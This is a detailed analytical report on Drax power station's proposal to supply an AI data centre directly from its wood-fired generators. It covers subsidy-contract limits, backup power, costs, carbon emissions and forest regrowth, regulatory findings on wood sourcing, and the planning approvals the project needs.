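The subsidised output and the data centre's supply would together account for less than half of what the station could produce. The station has recently produced much more than that. Bioenergy News' *Drax posts record renewable generation as it eyes data centre and storage* (2026) puts Drax's renewable output in 2025 at 15 TWh, nearly all of it from biomass.

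Drax would need more fuel. A tonne of pellets produces about 1.85 MWh of electricity, so generating 4.4 TWh a year would take roughly 2.4 million tonnes. That is more than half of the record 4.2 million tonnes that Drax's own pellet plants made in 2025. The fuel contracts Drax has announced are for the output under the CfD, so it would presumably have to find most of this fuel elsewhere.

In a statement quoted by Stan, Gardiner argues that direct supply would use "existing and underutilised generation capacity". He is right over the year as a whole, because from April 2027 the generators will be idle or nearly idle for most of the summer and much of the winter. If they ran more, the data centre would not need a new power station.

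A data centre runs all the time, including during the hours for which the government is paying to keep the station open. On a cold, still evening in January, Drax could send 2,580 MW to the grid without the data centre and 2,080 MW with it. It could still sell its full winter allowance of subsidised power by spreading the sales over about 2,060 hours instead of 1,660, but consumers would get less electricity when they needed it most.

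In a November 2025 answer to Parliament on Drax, Shanks cited NESO analysis that Britain could face greater risks to its electricity supply from 2027 to 2031 without large-scale biomass. NESO gave the department its advice on 15 January 2025, less than a month before ministers announced the deal. Drax made much the same argument at the time. In a report commissioned by Drax, Baringa (2025) assumed that all four units would close after March 2027 without support, and found that keeping them would reduce the cost of the electricity system. Drax therefore has to argue both that Britain needs this capacity and that it is underused. Both can be true, because a power station can be idle for most of the year and still be essential for a few hundred hours.

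A 500 MW data centre anywhere else on the grid would add just as much to demand on that January evening, so in that sense the private wire doesn't cause the problem. But a customer on the public grid helps pay for new capacity through the capacity market levy, and one supplied by private wire might not.

The simplest compromise would be for the data centre to give power back to the grid when electricity is scarce. If it did so for the 100 hours of the year when supply is tightest, it would lose only 1.1% of its yearly supply, and it could cover some of that with batteries or by postponing work such as training models. Whether a tenant would accept this depends on what it uses the site for, since a chatbot service cannot stop for an evening. Such an offer would do more to satisfy the security test than anything Drax has said about underused capacity.

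### What happens when a generator stops?

Data centre customers often expect power to be available at least 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. No single generating unit comes close to that. Cutler mentions a major planned outage on one of Drax's units in the summer of 2026, and such work typically takes weeks or months. Units also break down without warning.

Suppose each unit is out of service 10% of the time. A data centre that relied on one unit would have no power for 876 hours a year. With two units able to cover for each other, this would fall to about 88 hours, and with all four to just under an hour. The figures for two and four units are optimistic because they assume that the units fail independently. The units share a site, a fuel supply and a substation, so a fire in the pellet stores or a fault on the fuel conveyors could stop several of them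 at once. Pocklington's summary includes special terms for a "catastrophic outage" that shuts more than one unit for over nine months.

The spare unit also has to be running, because a large boiler can take many hours to start from cold. Even then, if two units each supplied 250 MW and one failed, the other might need 20 minutes or more to pick up the full load, so another source would have to supply the shortfall in the meantime.

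Batteries could cover short failures. Supplying 500 MW for half an hour takes 250 MWh of storage, and developers already build batteries of that size in Britain. Diesel generators could cover longer failures, but the data centre would need about 200 large ones, and they would be a poor way to supply it during a two-month repair.

The grid is the obvious backup, if the site can get rights to import another 500 MW that it might use only a few days a year. NESO already has to cope with the sudden loss of a 645 MW unit at Drax. If a unit serving the data centre failed, the grid would lose 145 MW of exports and gain 500 MW of demand. The total is the same 645 MW, so NESO would not need a larger emergency reserve. But it would need to be sure that the local network could deliver the power on a day when the rest of the station might also be off.

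Drax could reduce the backup it needs by keeping two units running all the time, but in summer it would have to burn expensive pellets on windy nights when the market price was £30/MWh or less, and sell the surplus at a loss. According to Pocklington's summary, the contract also requires every unit to average at least 22% of its capacity in winter. A unit that supplied 500 MW to the data centre all winter could send the grid an average of at most 22.5% of its capacity, even if it never broke down. Unless the direct supply counted towards the minimum, Drax would have to share that supply between units.

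Phase 3 would leave less spare capacity, because supplying 1 GW takes two units. The other two would have to cover breakdowns and maintenance as well as supply the public, and by then the station would mostly be a private supplier to one site.

### What would the power cost?

The price that Drax needs depends on whether it still receives the subsidy. If pellets cost about £165 a tonne delivered, which is a rough assumption, the fuel for each megawatt-hour costs about £90. The CfD guarantees around £162 per megawatt-hour in today's money, which leaves about £72 after fuel. On 6 TWh, that is about £430m a year for staff, maintenance, other fixed costs and profit.

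Until March 2031 the CfD would cover those fixed costs, so Drax could profitably sell extra power to a data centre at any price above £90/MWh. This could be attractive for Phase 2, but it also gives the LCCC a reason to scrutinise consumer value. At £100/MWh, a tenant would pay for the fuel and very little of the power station's fixed costs, while bill payers covered the rest.

After 2031, customers would have to pay the £430m. This would add £49/MWh if demand were a constant 1 GW, bringing the total to about £140/MWh. If the only customer were a 500 MW data centre, it would add £98/MWh, bringing the total to nearly £190/MWh, although Drax could cut its costs by closing units it no longer needed. Phase 2 alone would therefore be a weak basis for keeping the whole station open. Drax would also need Phase 3, a new subsidy or good sales to the grid.

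The comparison looks like this for 500 MW over a full year:

| Source of the price | Per MWh | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Drax's contracted sales for 2028 | £70.50 | £310m |
| Drax's contracted sales for 2027 | £85 | £370m |
| Fuel cost only | About £90 | About £390m |
| Direct supply of 1 GW without subsidy | About £140 | About £610m |
| CfD price | About £162 | About £710m |
| Grid power delivered to a large site | Perhaps £170 | Perhaps £750m |

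The contracted prices come from Drax's September 2026 update, and the 2028 figure covers only 0.2 TWh. The last row uses the same rough middle guess as the Phase 1 estimate.

Direct supply could cost a data centre about the same as grid power, or somewhat less. Wood-fired power at £140 is well above the wholesale price, but a data centre on the grid would also pay network charges and levies. Almost all of the advantage of direct supply comes from avoiding these charges, which other customers might then have to pay. The comparison leaves out the cost of backup, which the tenant would have to add.

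A company that wanted to be in Britain and could not get 500 MW elsewhere before the mid-2030s might well accept £140 per MWh. It would pay about £260m a year more than at a wholesale price of £80. At the cost Brookfield estimates for Phase 1, 500 MW of data centre would depreciate by about £1.9bn a year, so the extra cost of the power is significant but not decisive. But the shortage of connections may have eased by the 2030s, and Drax would then be selling expensive power without its main advantage.

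According to Nexithon Technologies, JPMorgan's analysts wrote that the announcement could raise expectations of the station running beyond March 2031. They did not say that anyone had agreed a price at which it could do so.

### What American regulators decided

The best-known attempt at direct supply from an existing power station is at Susquehanna, a nuclear plant of about 2.5 GW in Pennsylvania. In March 2024 its main owner, Talen Energy, sold a neighbouring data centre campus to Amazon for $650m, and Amazon planned to take up to 960 MW directly from the plant.

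The plant already had permission to supply 300 MW this way. When the regional grid operator, PJM, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve 480 MW, two large utility companies objected. They argued that the data centre would still depend on the grid, and that up to $140m a year in network costs could move to other customers. Talen replied that there should be no grid charges on power that never reached the grid.

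FERC rejected the request by two votes to one in November 2024 and confirmed the decision the following April. The majority found that PJM had not justified the special terms it wanted for this one site, but did not rule that direct supply was unlawful. The dissenting commissioner thought the decision would harm both grid reliability and America's position in AI.

Talen and Amazon then made a new agreement in June 2025, under which Amazon would buy up to 1,920 MW through the grid until 2042 and pay network charges. Talen expected about $18bn of revenue, which suggests a price of $60 to $80/MWh, or £45 to £60. That is less than half the likely price of unsubsidised power from Drax, and nuclear power's emissions are not disputed in the same way. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write general rules for data centres beside power stations, with charges that reflect how much each data centre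 relies on the grid.

Texas has a law closer to the clause in Drax's contract. Since 2025, a large new user there has needed the state regulator's approval to take power directly from an existing power station. The regulator first gets a study from the grid operator. It can then refuse or set conditions, such as requiring the data centre to cut its demand in an emergency or the power station to make its output available to the grid. The process must finish within 180 days, whereas Shanks gave no timetable for a decision on Drax.

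The British government could set similar conditions, allowing the 500 MW if the data centre pays a fair share of the network's costs and gives up its supply on the worst winter evenings. If the government refused, Drax could try selling the same power through the grid, as Talen did. But Amazon was buying from a plant that runs almost constantly at low cost. A tenant at Drax would have to pay for both the pellets and the network charges, and the site would need rights to import the full 500 MW.

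## How much carbon would the data centre's electricity emit?

At the grid's present mix, generating Phase 1's electricity would emit about 110,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year. A 500 MW Phase 2 supplied by the power station would use five times as much electricity but emit about 4 million tonnes a year, roughly 36 times as much. Britain's official accounts would leave out nearly all of the 4 million tonnes because they count CO2 from burning wood as zero. How much burning the wood would add to global warming depends mainly on how fast forests regrow and on whether Drax would have burned it anyway.

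### Phase 1: power from the grid

The carbon intensity of electricity is the amount of CO2 that power stations release for each unit they generate. In Britain it averaged about 125 kilograms per megawatt-hour (kg/MWh) in 2025. Phase 1 would use up to 876,000 MWh a year, which would emit about 110,000 tonnes of CO2 at that intensity. The government's clean power plan aims for well below 50 kg/MWh in 2030, and at 50 kg/MWh the same electricity would emit 44,000 tonnes. If carbon intensity fell in a straight line to 50 kg/MWh in 2030, it would be about 80 kg/MWh in 2028, when Phase 1 is due to open, and a full year's electricity would emit 70,000 tonnes.

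The grid's carbon intensity may not fall that fast. *UK renewables enjoy record year in 2025* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that gas generation rose in 2025 even though wind, solar and biomass all set records. Britain had closed its last coal station in 2024, and nuclear output was at its lowest for half a century. Electricity demand grew by 4 TWh in 2025, and Phase 1 alone could add almost 0.9 TWh.

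An average also doesn't show how much a new customer changes emissions. On a windy night Phase 1 might use power that would otherwise be wasted, but on a still evening a gas-fired power station would probably have to burn more gas. *UK's largest emitter Drax reports record emissions in 2025* (2026), by the think tank Ember, gives an average of 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour for gas power. If gas supplied all its electricity, Phase 1 would cause about 420,000 tonnes of emissions a year. The real effect in the late 2020s is probably between 70,000 and 420,000 tonnes a year.

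The government expects data centres in general to emit much less. In its analysis, which Carbon Brief examines in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, 11.2 GW of AI computing emits at most 142,000 tonnes a year by 2035. If those sites ran constantly, that would be about 1.4 kg/MWh, which is only possible on a grid with almost no fossil fuel. At today's carbon intensity, Phase 1 would emit three-quarters of the 142,000 tonnes with less than 1% of the capacity. Carbon Brief also warns that if clean power grows more slowly than demand, data centres could keep gas power stations open for longer.

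Drax would burn extra wood only if the data centre's demand raised the market price of electricity enough to make it worthwhile. Phase 1 would therefore not be wood-powered in any useful sense, even though some of the power station's electricity would physically flow to it whenever the station was running. A tenant could buy renewable energy certificates and report zero emissions from its electricity without necessarily changing what any power station burned.

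### Why Drax is both "renewable" and the largest emitter

Drax power station released greenhouse gases equivalent to 14.1 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025. According to Ember, this made it the UK's largest single emitter for the eleventh year running. The second largest, Pembroke gas power station, released 3.3 million tonnes. Ember took the Drax figure from Drax's *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2026), so nobody seriously disputes the amount released from the chimneys.

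The station generated 15.4 TWh that year, so it emitted about 0.92 tonnes per megawatt-hour. This is nearly twice Ember's figure for gas, because wood gives less heat per tonne of carbon. On its results page, *Enabling a secure energy transition* (2026), Drax reports group emissions of 35 tonnes per gigawatt-hour, or 0.035 tonnes per megawatt-hour. This figure is much lower because it leaves out the carbon from the wood.

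Drax can do this because of a rule under the UN climate convention. The country where trees are felled records the lost carbon in its land-use accounts. To avoid counting the same carbon twice, Britain records zero when Drax burns the wood. Almost all of the carbon belongs in other countries' accounts, because Drax imports nearly all its fuel. In 2025 the United States and Canada supplied 86.7% of it, according to Ember, and nearly all the rest came from elsewhere in Europe, mainly Latvia.

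This is a sensible way to add up the world's emissions, but a buyer cannot use it to decide whether wood is better than gas. It also depends on the harvesting countries keeping good accounts, and in January 2026 the US government announced that it would leave the convention. Even complete accounts show only the net change across a country's forests. If American forests absorb slightly less carbon because of pellet mills, the accounts still show forests absorbing carbon and do not attribute the reduction to Drax.

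Britain does count emissions from the fuel used to dry, process and ship the pellets when it decides whether the wood qualifies for subsidy. Drax has generally put these supply-chain emissions at around 100 kg/MWh. At that rate, Phase 2 would add roughly 0.4 million tonnes a year, most of it released outside Britain.

Counting the chimney emissions as zero also saves Drax a lot of money. British gas power stations must buy an allowance for each tonne of CO2 they release, but Drax doesn't have to buy any for its wood. If allowances cost £50 a tonne, paying for the chimney emissions would add about £46/MWh to power that might already cost £140/MWh without subsidy. A tenant signing a contract that runs into the 2040s would want to know who pays if a future government changes the rule.

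The calculation behind the "largest emitter" label is a fair measure of the carbon the station puts into the air, although Drax has called it "flawed", as BusinessGreen's *Drax branded UK's 'biggest carbon polluter' in latest biomass subsidy row* reports. Drax's better argument is that forests reabsorb the carbon.

### Does regrowth cancel the emissions?

When a new tree replaces a felled one, it can eventually absorb as much carbon as the power station released by burning the old one. Nothing comparable happens with coal or gas. Foresters also tend to look at a whole region instead of a single plot. They cut a small part of the region each year while the rest keeps growing, so its total carbon can stay level or rise. Some of the wood would have released its carbon soon anyway, because sawdust rots and logging crews often burn branches at the roadside.

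The main objection is that regrowth takes time. Suppose a forest reabsorbs 2% of the emitted carbon each year, and so all of it in 50 years. Generating a megawatt-hour from wood emits 0.92 tonnes, against 0.48 for gas. Regrowth would take about 24 years to make up the difference, after which wood would do better than gas. Matching wind or nuclear power would take nearly 50 years.

A power station also burns a new batch of wood every year. If Drax released 8 million tonnes a year from 2031 to 2050, the total would be 160 million tonnes. On the same assumption, the forests would have taken back only about a fifth of that by the end of 2050, Britain's legal deadline for reaching net zero.

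Scientists call the carbon still in the air a "carbon debt". Biofuelwatch's *Open Letter to Data Centre Operators and Investors* quotes a 2021 letter in which 500 scientists wrote that burning wood increases warming "for decades to centuries", even when it replaces coal. The regional argument does not fully rebut this point, because a region with a steady stock of carbon might have stored more if nobody had cut the trees. The US environmental group NRDC calls this loss "foregone carbon sequestration" in *Drax Purchase Would Implicate the United Kingdom in Loss of Canadian Forests*, and adds that logging also releases carbon from the soil.

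Estimates vary widely with the source of the wood. In 2014 Anna Stephenson and David MacKay, of the British government's energy department, modelled many ways of supplying North American wood to British power stations. Some emitted less than 200 kg/MWh, mainly those using waste that would otherwise rot or burn. Others, such as extra logging in natural forests, could emit more than coal even when emissions were counted over 40 or 100 years. In 2018 John Sterman of MIT and two colleagues estimated that if pellets from forests in the eastern United States replaced coal, regrowth would take between 44 and 104 years to offset the extra carbon dioxide, provided the land stayed forest.

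Spatial Informatics Group, a consultancy, modelled the pellets from Drax's three American mills and found that burning them in Britain increases carbon pollution (*Biomass Factsheet*, 2024). The finding is useful evidence, but it is an estimate that relies on assumptions about where the mills got their wood, and two environmental groups commissioned the work.

Drax burns a mixture of sawmill leftovers, thinnings and low-grade logs, so its average emissions could be much lower than the worst cases in these studies and still far from carbon neutral. But the data centre's emissions depend more on the extra wood burned to supply it than on this average. Sawmills won't cut more timber to meet demand for pellets, so the extra pellets tend to come from thinnings and logs.

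The fall in Drax's own demand for pellets could offset this at first. Its new subsidy covers about 3.2 million tonnes of pellets a year, less than half of what the station burned in 2025, according to Biofuelwatch (2026). The mills could probably use the freed capacity to supply Phase 2, unless they have closed or found other buyers by then.

### Where do 4.9 and 8.6 million tonnes come from?

Campaigners who want Brookfield, Radiant and Qai to leave the project say it would need 4.9 million tonnes of wood and release an additional 8.6 million tonnes of carbon every year. Their online petition, Action Network's *Stop Drax's Dirty Data Centre*, credits both figures to NRDC. NRDC does not appear to have published the calculation, but the figures are easy to check against the station's own performance.

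On these figures, supplying a constant 1 GW would burn 0.56 tonnes of wood and emit 0.98 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. The station's own rates are about 0.54 tonnes of wood and 0.92 tonnes of CO2.

| Power taken directly from the station, all year | Pellets, million tonnes | CO2 at the chimney, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC's figures, as campaigners quote them | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| 1 GW | 4.7 | 8.0 |
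| 900 MW (a 1 GW site with Phase 1 on the grid) | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 500 MW (Phase 2) | 2.4 | 4.0 |

NRDC's figures are therefore about right for a full gigawatt of wood-fired power and slightly high for the plan as Drax describes it. They hardly apply to Phase 1. Actual emissions would be somewhat lower than the figure in each row, because the site would rarely run at full load.

Byline Times' *Keir Starmer’s Government Allows UK’s Biggest Polluter to Power AI* (2026) gives another very different figure, saying the data centre would push the station's emissions back up to around 11 million tonnes a year. Adding the emissions from 500 MW of direct supply to the 6.6 million tonnes the article forecasts under the new subsidy contract gives a similar total. But the article, published in May, also says the first 100 MW would bypass the grid, which is not the plan Drax announced in November.

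### Would the emissions be additional?

Campaigners call the 8.6 million tonnes "additional". This claim is harder to check than the amount, because it depends on what the station would do without a data centre. Ember expects the station's emissions to fall to about 5.8 million tonnes a year between 2027 and 2031, unless Drax generates more without subsidy. Drax has no subsidy contract after that period.

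| Without the data centre | What direct supply would add at Drax each year |
|---|---|
| To March 2031: about 6 TWh a year, and the subsidy limit stays the same | 4.0 million tonnes from Phase 2 |
| To March 2031: the same, but the LCCC lowers the limit in proportion to the 500 MW | About 2.9 million tonnes from Phase 2 |
| After March 2031: the station closes | 7.2 million tonnes, plus emissions from any power it still sold to the grid |
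| After March 2031: a new subsidy supports about 6 TWh a year | Up to 7.2 million tonnes |
| After March 2031: the station runs as much as in 2025 | Possibly very little |

The last row is the best case for Drax, but even then the data centre could raise emissions elsewhere. If the station sent 900 MW to the data centre instead of the public grid, other generators would have to replace nearly 8 TWh a year. If they all burned gas, they would emit about 3.8 million tonnes a year.

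It is also the least likely case in the table. When ministers extended the subsidy to 2031, they said biomass without carbon capture "is not a long-term solution". *Burning trees to power AI, really?* (Ernsting and Palgrave, 2025) quotes that statement against the project. According to Byline Times, the Climate Change Committee, which advises the government, thinks large biomass stations without carbon capture should close after 2027 if Britain is to meet its climate targets.

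Drax's own case for the project supports the campaigners. Gardiner says the later phases would keep the station open. If so, most of the station's emissions after March 2031 would happen because of the data centre, and Drax couldn't easily argue that it would have burned the wood anyway.

The comparison should also include the tenant's alternatives. A 900 MW data centre elsewhere on the British grid would account for about 0.4 million tonnes a year at 50 kg/MWh. If it ran on its own gas turbines, it would emit nearer 3.8 million tonnes. Wood would be better than gas only if the forests regrew quickly enough.

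### What regulators found about the wood

In May 2023 Ofgem, which administers Drax's current subsidy, began investigating the data Drax had submitted about its wood. In August 2024 it concluded that Drax had lacked adequate controls and had misreported data for April 2021 to March 2022. Drax agreed to pay £25m, formally as a voluntary payment rather than a fine.

But Ofgem found no evidence that Drax had broken the subsidy scheme's rule that at least 70% of the biomass must come from sustainable sources. It described the errors as technical and found no sign that Drax had received too much subsidy. Ofgem's staff had reviewed more than 3,000 documents, including reports on the Canadian supply chain that Drax had commissioned from the accountants KPMG. Ofgem received those reports in confidence, so outsiders could not check its interpretation of them.

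Gardiner responded that there was no evidence of deliberate misreporting and that Drax was investing to make its data more reliable. The Herald reported that Matt Williams of NRDC called the £25m "a drop in the ocean" compared with the subsidies Drax wanted. The £25m was less than 5% of the £548m that Ofgem estimates Drax's certificates were worth in 2023/24.

Arguments about Drax's wood sourcing continued after the payment. In the House of Lords in December 2025, a peer raised a report about wood from old-growth forests in Canada. The minister replied that there were questions for both Drax and the report's authors, according to Westminster Brief. In early 2026, newspapers reported on employment tribunal documents in which people inside Drax had privately questioned its public statements about sourcing.

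The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees what listed companies tell investors, began its own investigation in August 2025 into whether Drax's annual reports for 2021 to 2023 had misled investors about the Canadian wood. The FCA closed the case on 18 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drax Group Says UK FCA Closes Probe Related to Biomass Sourcing* (2026). It said it had not found evidence that justified further action. Gardiner said he was pleased and that Drax had worked constructively with the regulator (Alliance News, 2026). The decision clears Drax of the specific suspicion about its annual reports, but the FCA was not judging whether the wood was sustainable.

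An audit is a better test of that. Shanks told Parliament in March 2026 that Ofgem and Drax had appointed the accountants Forvis Mazars in September 2025 to check Drax's data across its global supply chain. In *Progress update on independent audit of Drax*, Ofgem reported that the first phase, which covered Canada, had found some gaps in Drax's documentation but no new compliance problem that needed investigating. The auditors still had to review the other countries, including the United States. The United States matters most for the data centre because Drax plans to buy a larger share of its wood there.

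### Stricter rules from 2027

The new CfD raises the required share of sustainable biomass from 70% to 100%. Supply-chain emissions must fall by about 36%, and the government will pay no subsidy for wood from primary or old-growth forests, according to Byline Times. Byline Times also says the data centre plan "sidesteps sustainability standards entirely". That seems wrong for Phase 2, at least until March 2031. Drax's contract announcement says the sustainability requirement covers all biomass used at the station, with more auditing, so it should apply whether or not a given megawatt-hour earns subsidy.

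The rules have two large gaps, however. The contract limits how much output can earn subsidy, but Biofuelwatch points out that it doesn't limit how much wood Drax can burn. The sustainability tests mostly concern how people manage the forest and how much fuel the supply chain uses. Wood from a legal, well-managed forest can pass them even if regrowing trees would take decades to reabsorb the carbon released by burning it.

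The government will also lose its main way of enforcing these standards when the contract ends, unless it introduces a new subsidy or law. The contract ends just before Phase 3 would increase the data centre's demand for wood. The tenant could require equivalent standards in its PPA, and a technology company with climate targets might do so.

### What carbon capture would change

Drax proposed in 2019 to capture the CO2 from its chimneys and store it under the North Sea. In a typical system, the exhaust passes through a liquid that absorbs the CO2. Heating the liquid releases the gas in nearly pure form, ready for a pipeline. The process can capture around 90% of the CO2, but it uses a lot of the station's energy, so Drax would have to burn more wood for each megawatt-hour it delivered.

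Leaving that extra wood aside, capture at Phase 2 would store about 3.6 million tonnes a year and let 0.4 million escape. Official accounts count emissions from burning the wood as zero, so they would record the 3.6 million as carbon removed from the air. Someone who gave no credit for forest regrowth would count the 0.4 million and another 0.4 million from the supply chain, for a total of 0.8 million. That is a fifth of the chimney emissions without capture, so the dispute about forests would matter much less.

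Local leaders had this in mind when they bid unsuccessfully for AI Growth Zone status in June 2025. The regional mayor, David Skaith, promised a path to "the world's first carbon-negative data centre" (Harrison-Broninski, 2026, *UK government rejects bid for biomass-powered AI growth zone*). Drax has since written down its investment in carbon capture. Gardiner said in December 2025 that the capture project needed government support and a regional network to transport and store the gas. Ember estimates that it would need around £30bn in new subsidy, more than the entire announced budget for carbon capture, which is up to £21.7bn over 25 years. The energy department told Byline Times that it had made no final decision on large projects of this kind.

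A data centre could make carbon capture somewhat cheaper per tonne, because the equipment would run steadily instead of standing idle for most of the year. But Drax has neither a subsidy for the capture plant nor a pipeline to take the CO2 away, so the CO2 from Phase 2 would almost certainly go into the air for at least the first few years.

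## Which approvals are needed, and who supports or opposes the project?

Phase 1 needs planning permission, most likely from North Yorkshire Council, and Drax was still preparing its application in November 2026. Drax says the project fits the government's new Data Centre Covenant, but the government has not confirmed this. The government had already rejected a bid to make the site an AI Growth Zone. The regional mayor and the council supported that bid, and more than 100 campaign groups opposed it, mainly because Drax burns wood.

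Planning permission is one of several approvals the project may need:

| Approval | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | North Yorkshire Council or ministers | Every phase |
| Right to import power | NESO | Phase 1, and any grid backup for later phases |
| Consent under the subsidy contract | The government and the LCCC | Direct supply before March 2031 |
| Environmental permit | Environment Agency | Large backup generators |
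| National security clearance | Ministers | Possibly the joint venture's purchase or lease of land |

Enough diesel generators to back up a 100 MW site would need an environmental permit even if they ran only for tests and emergencies.

### Council or ministers?

English councils decide most planning applications, and North Yorkshire's strategic planning committee handles the largest ones in the area. In September 2026, the committee approved Drax's plan to remove up to 23.5 million tonnes of old coal ash from a mound beside the power station, according to *Decades of ash to be moved from Drax* (Willis, 2026). Three residents objected, and the committee limited when Drax could work at the site.

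A council is supposed to decide a major application within 13 weeks, or 16 if the project needs an environmental impact assessment. Large applications often take longer because the council and the developer agree to extend the deadline. Ministers can "call in" an application and decide it themselves, or rule on an appeal if the council refuses permission.

The alternative is the national regime for major infrastructure, which Parliament created in 2008 for projects such as power stations and ports. A data centre enters it only if the developer asks for a direction and a minister agrees that the project is nationally significant. The Planning Inspectorate then examines the application and a minister decides it. The government is still writing the policy for these decisions. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026)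 is open for comment until 8 January 2027.

The national route is slower. A developer often spends a year or more preparing the application. The examination can take six months, after which the inspectors have three months to report and the minister has another three to decide. Drax used this route for its carbon capture plant, applying in May 2022 and getting consent about 20 months later. The inspectors reported on 17 October 2023 and the government gave consent on 16 January 2024, according to its decision letter, DESNZ's *Application for Development Consent for Drax Bioenergy with Carbon Capture and Storage* (2024).

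If Drax had applied for the data centre in December 2026 and waited as long, it would have had a decision in August 2028, several months after Phase 1 is supposed to open, so only the council route fits that timetable. The national route might suit the later phases better, because one consent can cover several connected pieces of work and Drax would have more time.

### Had Drax applied by December 2026?

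In *Drax unveils plan for data centre at power station*, a BBC report from December 2025, a company spokesperson said Drax had not submitted a planning application. By 1 January 2026, North Yorkshire Council had received an application of some kind describing a large data centre at the site. This was probably a preliminary request, such as one asking the council what an environmental assessment should cover, because Drax was still preparing its planning application in September.

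Two days after the November announcement, Nexithon Technologies wrote that Drax expected public consultation to begin that month. Drax's project page, which was updated in November, also links to information about a "community consultation". The consultation had therefore probably started by early December or was about to start. Drax had not announced that it had submitted the full application.

The council will have to decide how much of the project to assess at once. Phase 1 is a 100 MW data centre that runs on grid power, but Drax is advertising a site ten times as large that would run mostly on wood. Opponents could argue that the council should consider the emissions from the later phases before it allows the first. They could cite a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that a council should have considered the emissions from burning oil before it approved the wells to extract it. Drax could reply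 that Phase 1 can operate without the later phases, which are uncertain and would need their own permissions.

A mistake over the environmental assessment could delay the project by months, because opponents have six weeks after a decision to ask for a judicial review. In January 2026 the government conceded a legal challenge to its approval of a 90 MW data centre at Iver, in Buckinghamshire, after campaigners objected to the lack of a full environmental assessment. A thorough assessment at Drax would take longer to prepare but would make the permission harder to overturn.

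### What the Data Centre Covenant requires

HM Treasury published *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) with the Budget on 28 October, six days before Drax announced the partnership. The covenant sets five tests, covering energy bills, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. The government encourages all data centres to meet them, and "strategic" data centres must meet them to get extra help.

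Drax says its project matches the criteria, according to Nexithon Technologies. The plan fits some of the tests much better than others:

| Test | What a strategic data centre should do | How the Drax plan compares |
|---|---|---|
| Energy bills | Cover the energy costs it creates and help spread the system's fixed costs | Phase 1 would pay normal grid charges, but the later phases would avoid many of them |
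| Local investment | Agree a Local Benefit Plan in proportion to its size | Drax and Brookfield expect to set up a fund but have given no amount |
| Environment | Use energy and water efficiently, and reuse heat where there is a local user | Drax has not published a design |
| Jobs and industry | Create lasting jobs and apprenticeships, favour British suppliers and support British AI hardware | Drax has given no targets, and most of the chips would probably come from Nvidia |
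| Security | Strengthen Britain's security | The site would be in Britain but have foreign owners |

The energy test is the most awkward for Drax, because direct supply would let a 500 MW data centre avoid about £145m a year in Renewables Obligation costs, which other customers would have to pay instead. If the government applies the test strictly, it could ask the tenant to pay an equivalent amount, which would remove much of the saving.

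The Covenant's efficiency standard looks achievable. It is a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, meaning the whole site uses no more than 1.3 times as much electricity as its computers. If 78% of the power reaches the computers, as Bernstein assumes for a modern AI data centre, the figure would be 1.28.

Hunt's article includes an aerial photograph of the power station with a large greenhouse complex beside it. Greenhouses can use low-temperature heat, so the data centre might have a nearby customer for its waste heat.

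### What Drax would get in return

The Chancellor, John Healey, said in his Budget speech that "critical data centres will get the grid connections they need" and that they could build their own power generation while they waited, if necessary (Hunt). *'Completely lacking in teeth'* (Alexander, 2026) describes a "ministerial control centre" that would reserve grid connections, allocate extra power capacity and speed up planning.

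Drax already has generators, so permission to build temporary ones would help it little. Faster approval to import power would help much more, for Phase 1 and for grid backup in the later phases. Nothing in the five tests suggests that a strategic data centre could skip the separate consent that Drax needs under its subsidy contract.

As of early December 2026, Drax's claim to fit the Covenant was its own assessment. The Covenant does not yet define which data centres are strategic (Bot Mutiny, *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres*, 2026), so any company would find it hard to show that it qualifies. Drax has a reasonable case on size, since 600 MW by 2031 would equal a tenth of the 6 GW the government wants by 2030, though Phase 1 alone would provide less than 2%.

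Environmental groups object to the Covenant for reasons beyond Drax. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, which coordinates campaigns against data centres there, told Alexander that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". BusinessGreen's *British Datacentre Covenant* (2026) reports fears that on-site generation will increase fossil fuel use. A data centre at Drax could avoid this increase, but only by burning more wood.

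### The failed bid for an AI Growth Zone

By October 2026 the government had announced five AI Growth Zones, two in England, two in Wales and one in Scotland, according to Harrison-Broninski.

The York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority, led by the region's mayor, announced its bid in June 2025, with Drax, North Yorkshire Council and the University of York as partners. The bid proposed a 1.2 GW data centre at the power station, with equipment from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to capture at least 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to ServerNews.

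The rejection became public through a letter from Sarah Thompson, a pro-vice-chancellor at the university. In early August 2026, she told students who had campaigned against the bid that the government was no longer considering Drax as a site. Harrison-Broninski reported the letter in October.

The government reportedly decided that the bid did not meet its selection criteria. ServerNews, based on a report by the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, says the bid had no convincing plan for the power supply, posed environmental problems and offered unclear economic benefits for local people. It does not identify who gave these reasons, so they are less reliable than a published decision would be.

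A government official could reasonably have thought the power plan was weak and doubted that Drax would be able to supply 1.2 GW of "carbon-negative" power, even though the site has 2.6 GW of generators. Drax can ask to send only 500 MW to a data centre before April 2031, and it has no agreed income for the station after that. The carbon capture equipment also had neither a subsidy nor a pipeline.

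Drax says it was happy to support the region's bid but never relied on it. That is consistent with what it told investors in December 2025, long before the rejection, when it described a first phase of about 100 MW. The government refused special help for the site but did not forbid a data centre there.

Campaigners say they helped to stop the bid. More than 60 organisations wrote to the government in July 2025, according to The Canary's *Campaigners urge Labour not to grant funding* (2025), and students at York campaigned against the university's involvement. Both may have had some influence, particularly if ministers were already worried about the environmental case. An expanded letter from 106 groups, Biofuelwatch's *OPEN LETTER* (2026), cannot have caused the decision, because it is dated 20 August 2026, after Thompson had told the students that Drax was no longer being considered. The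 reported objections to the power plan and the economic case would have been good reasons to reject the bid even without a campaign.

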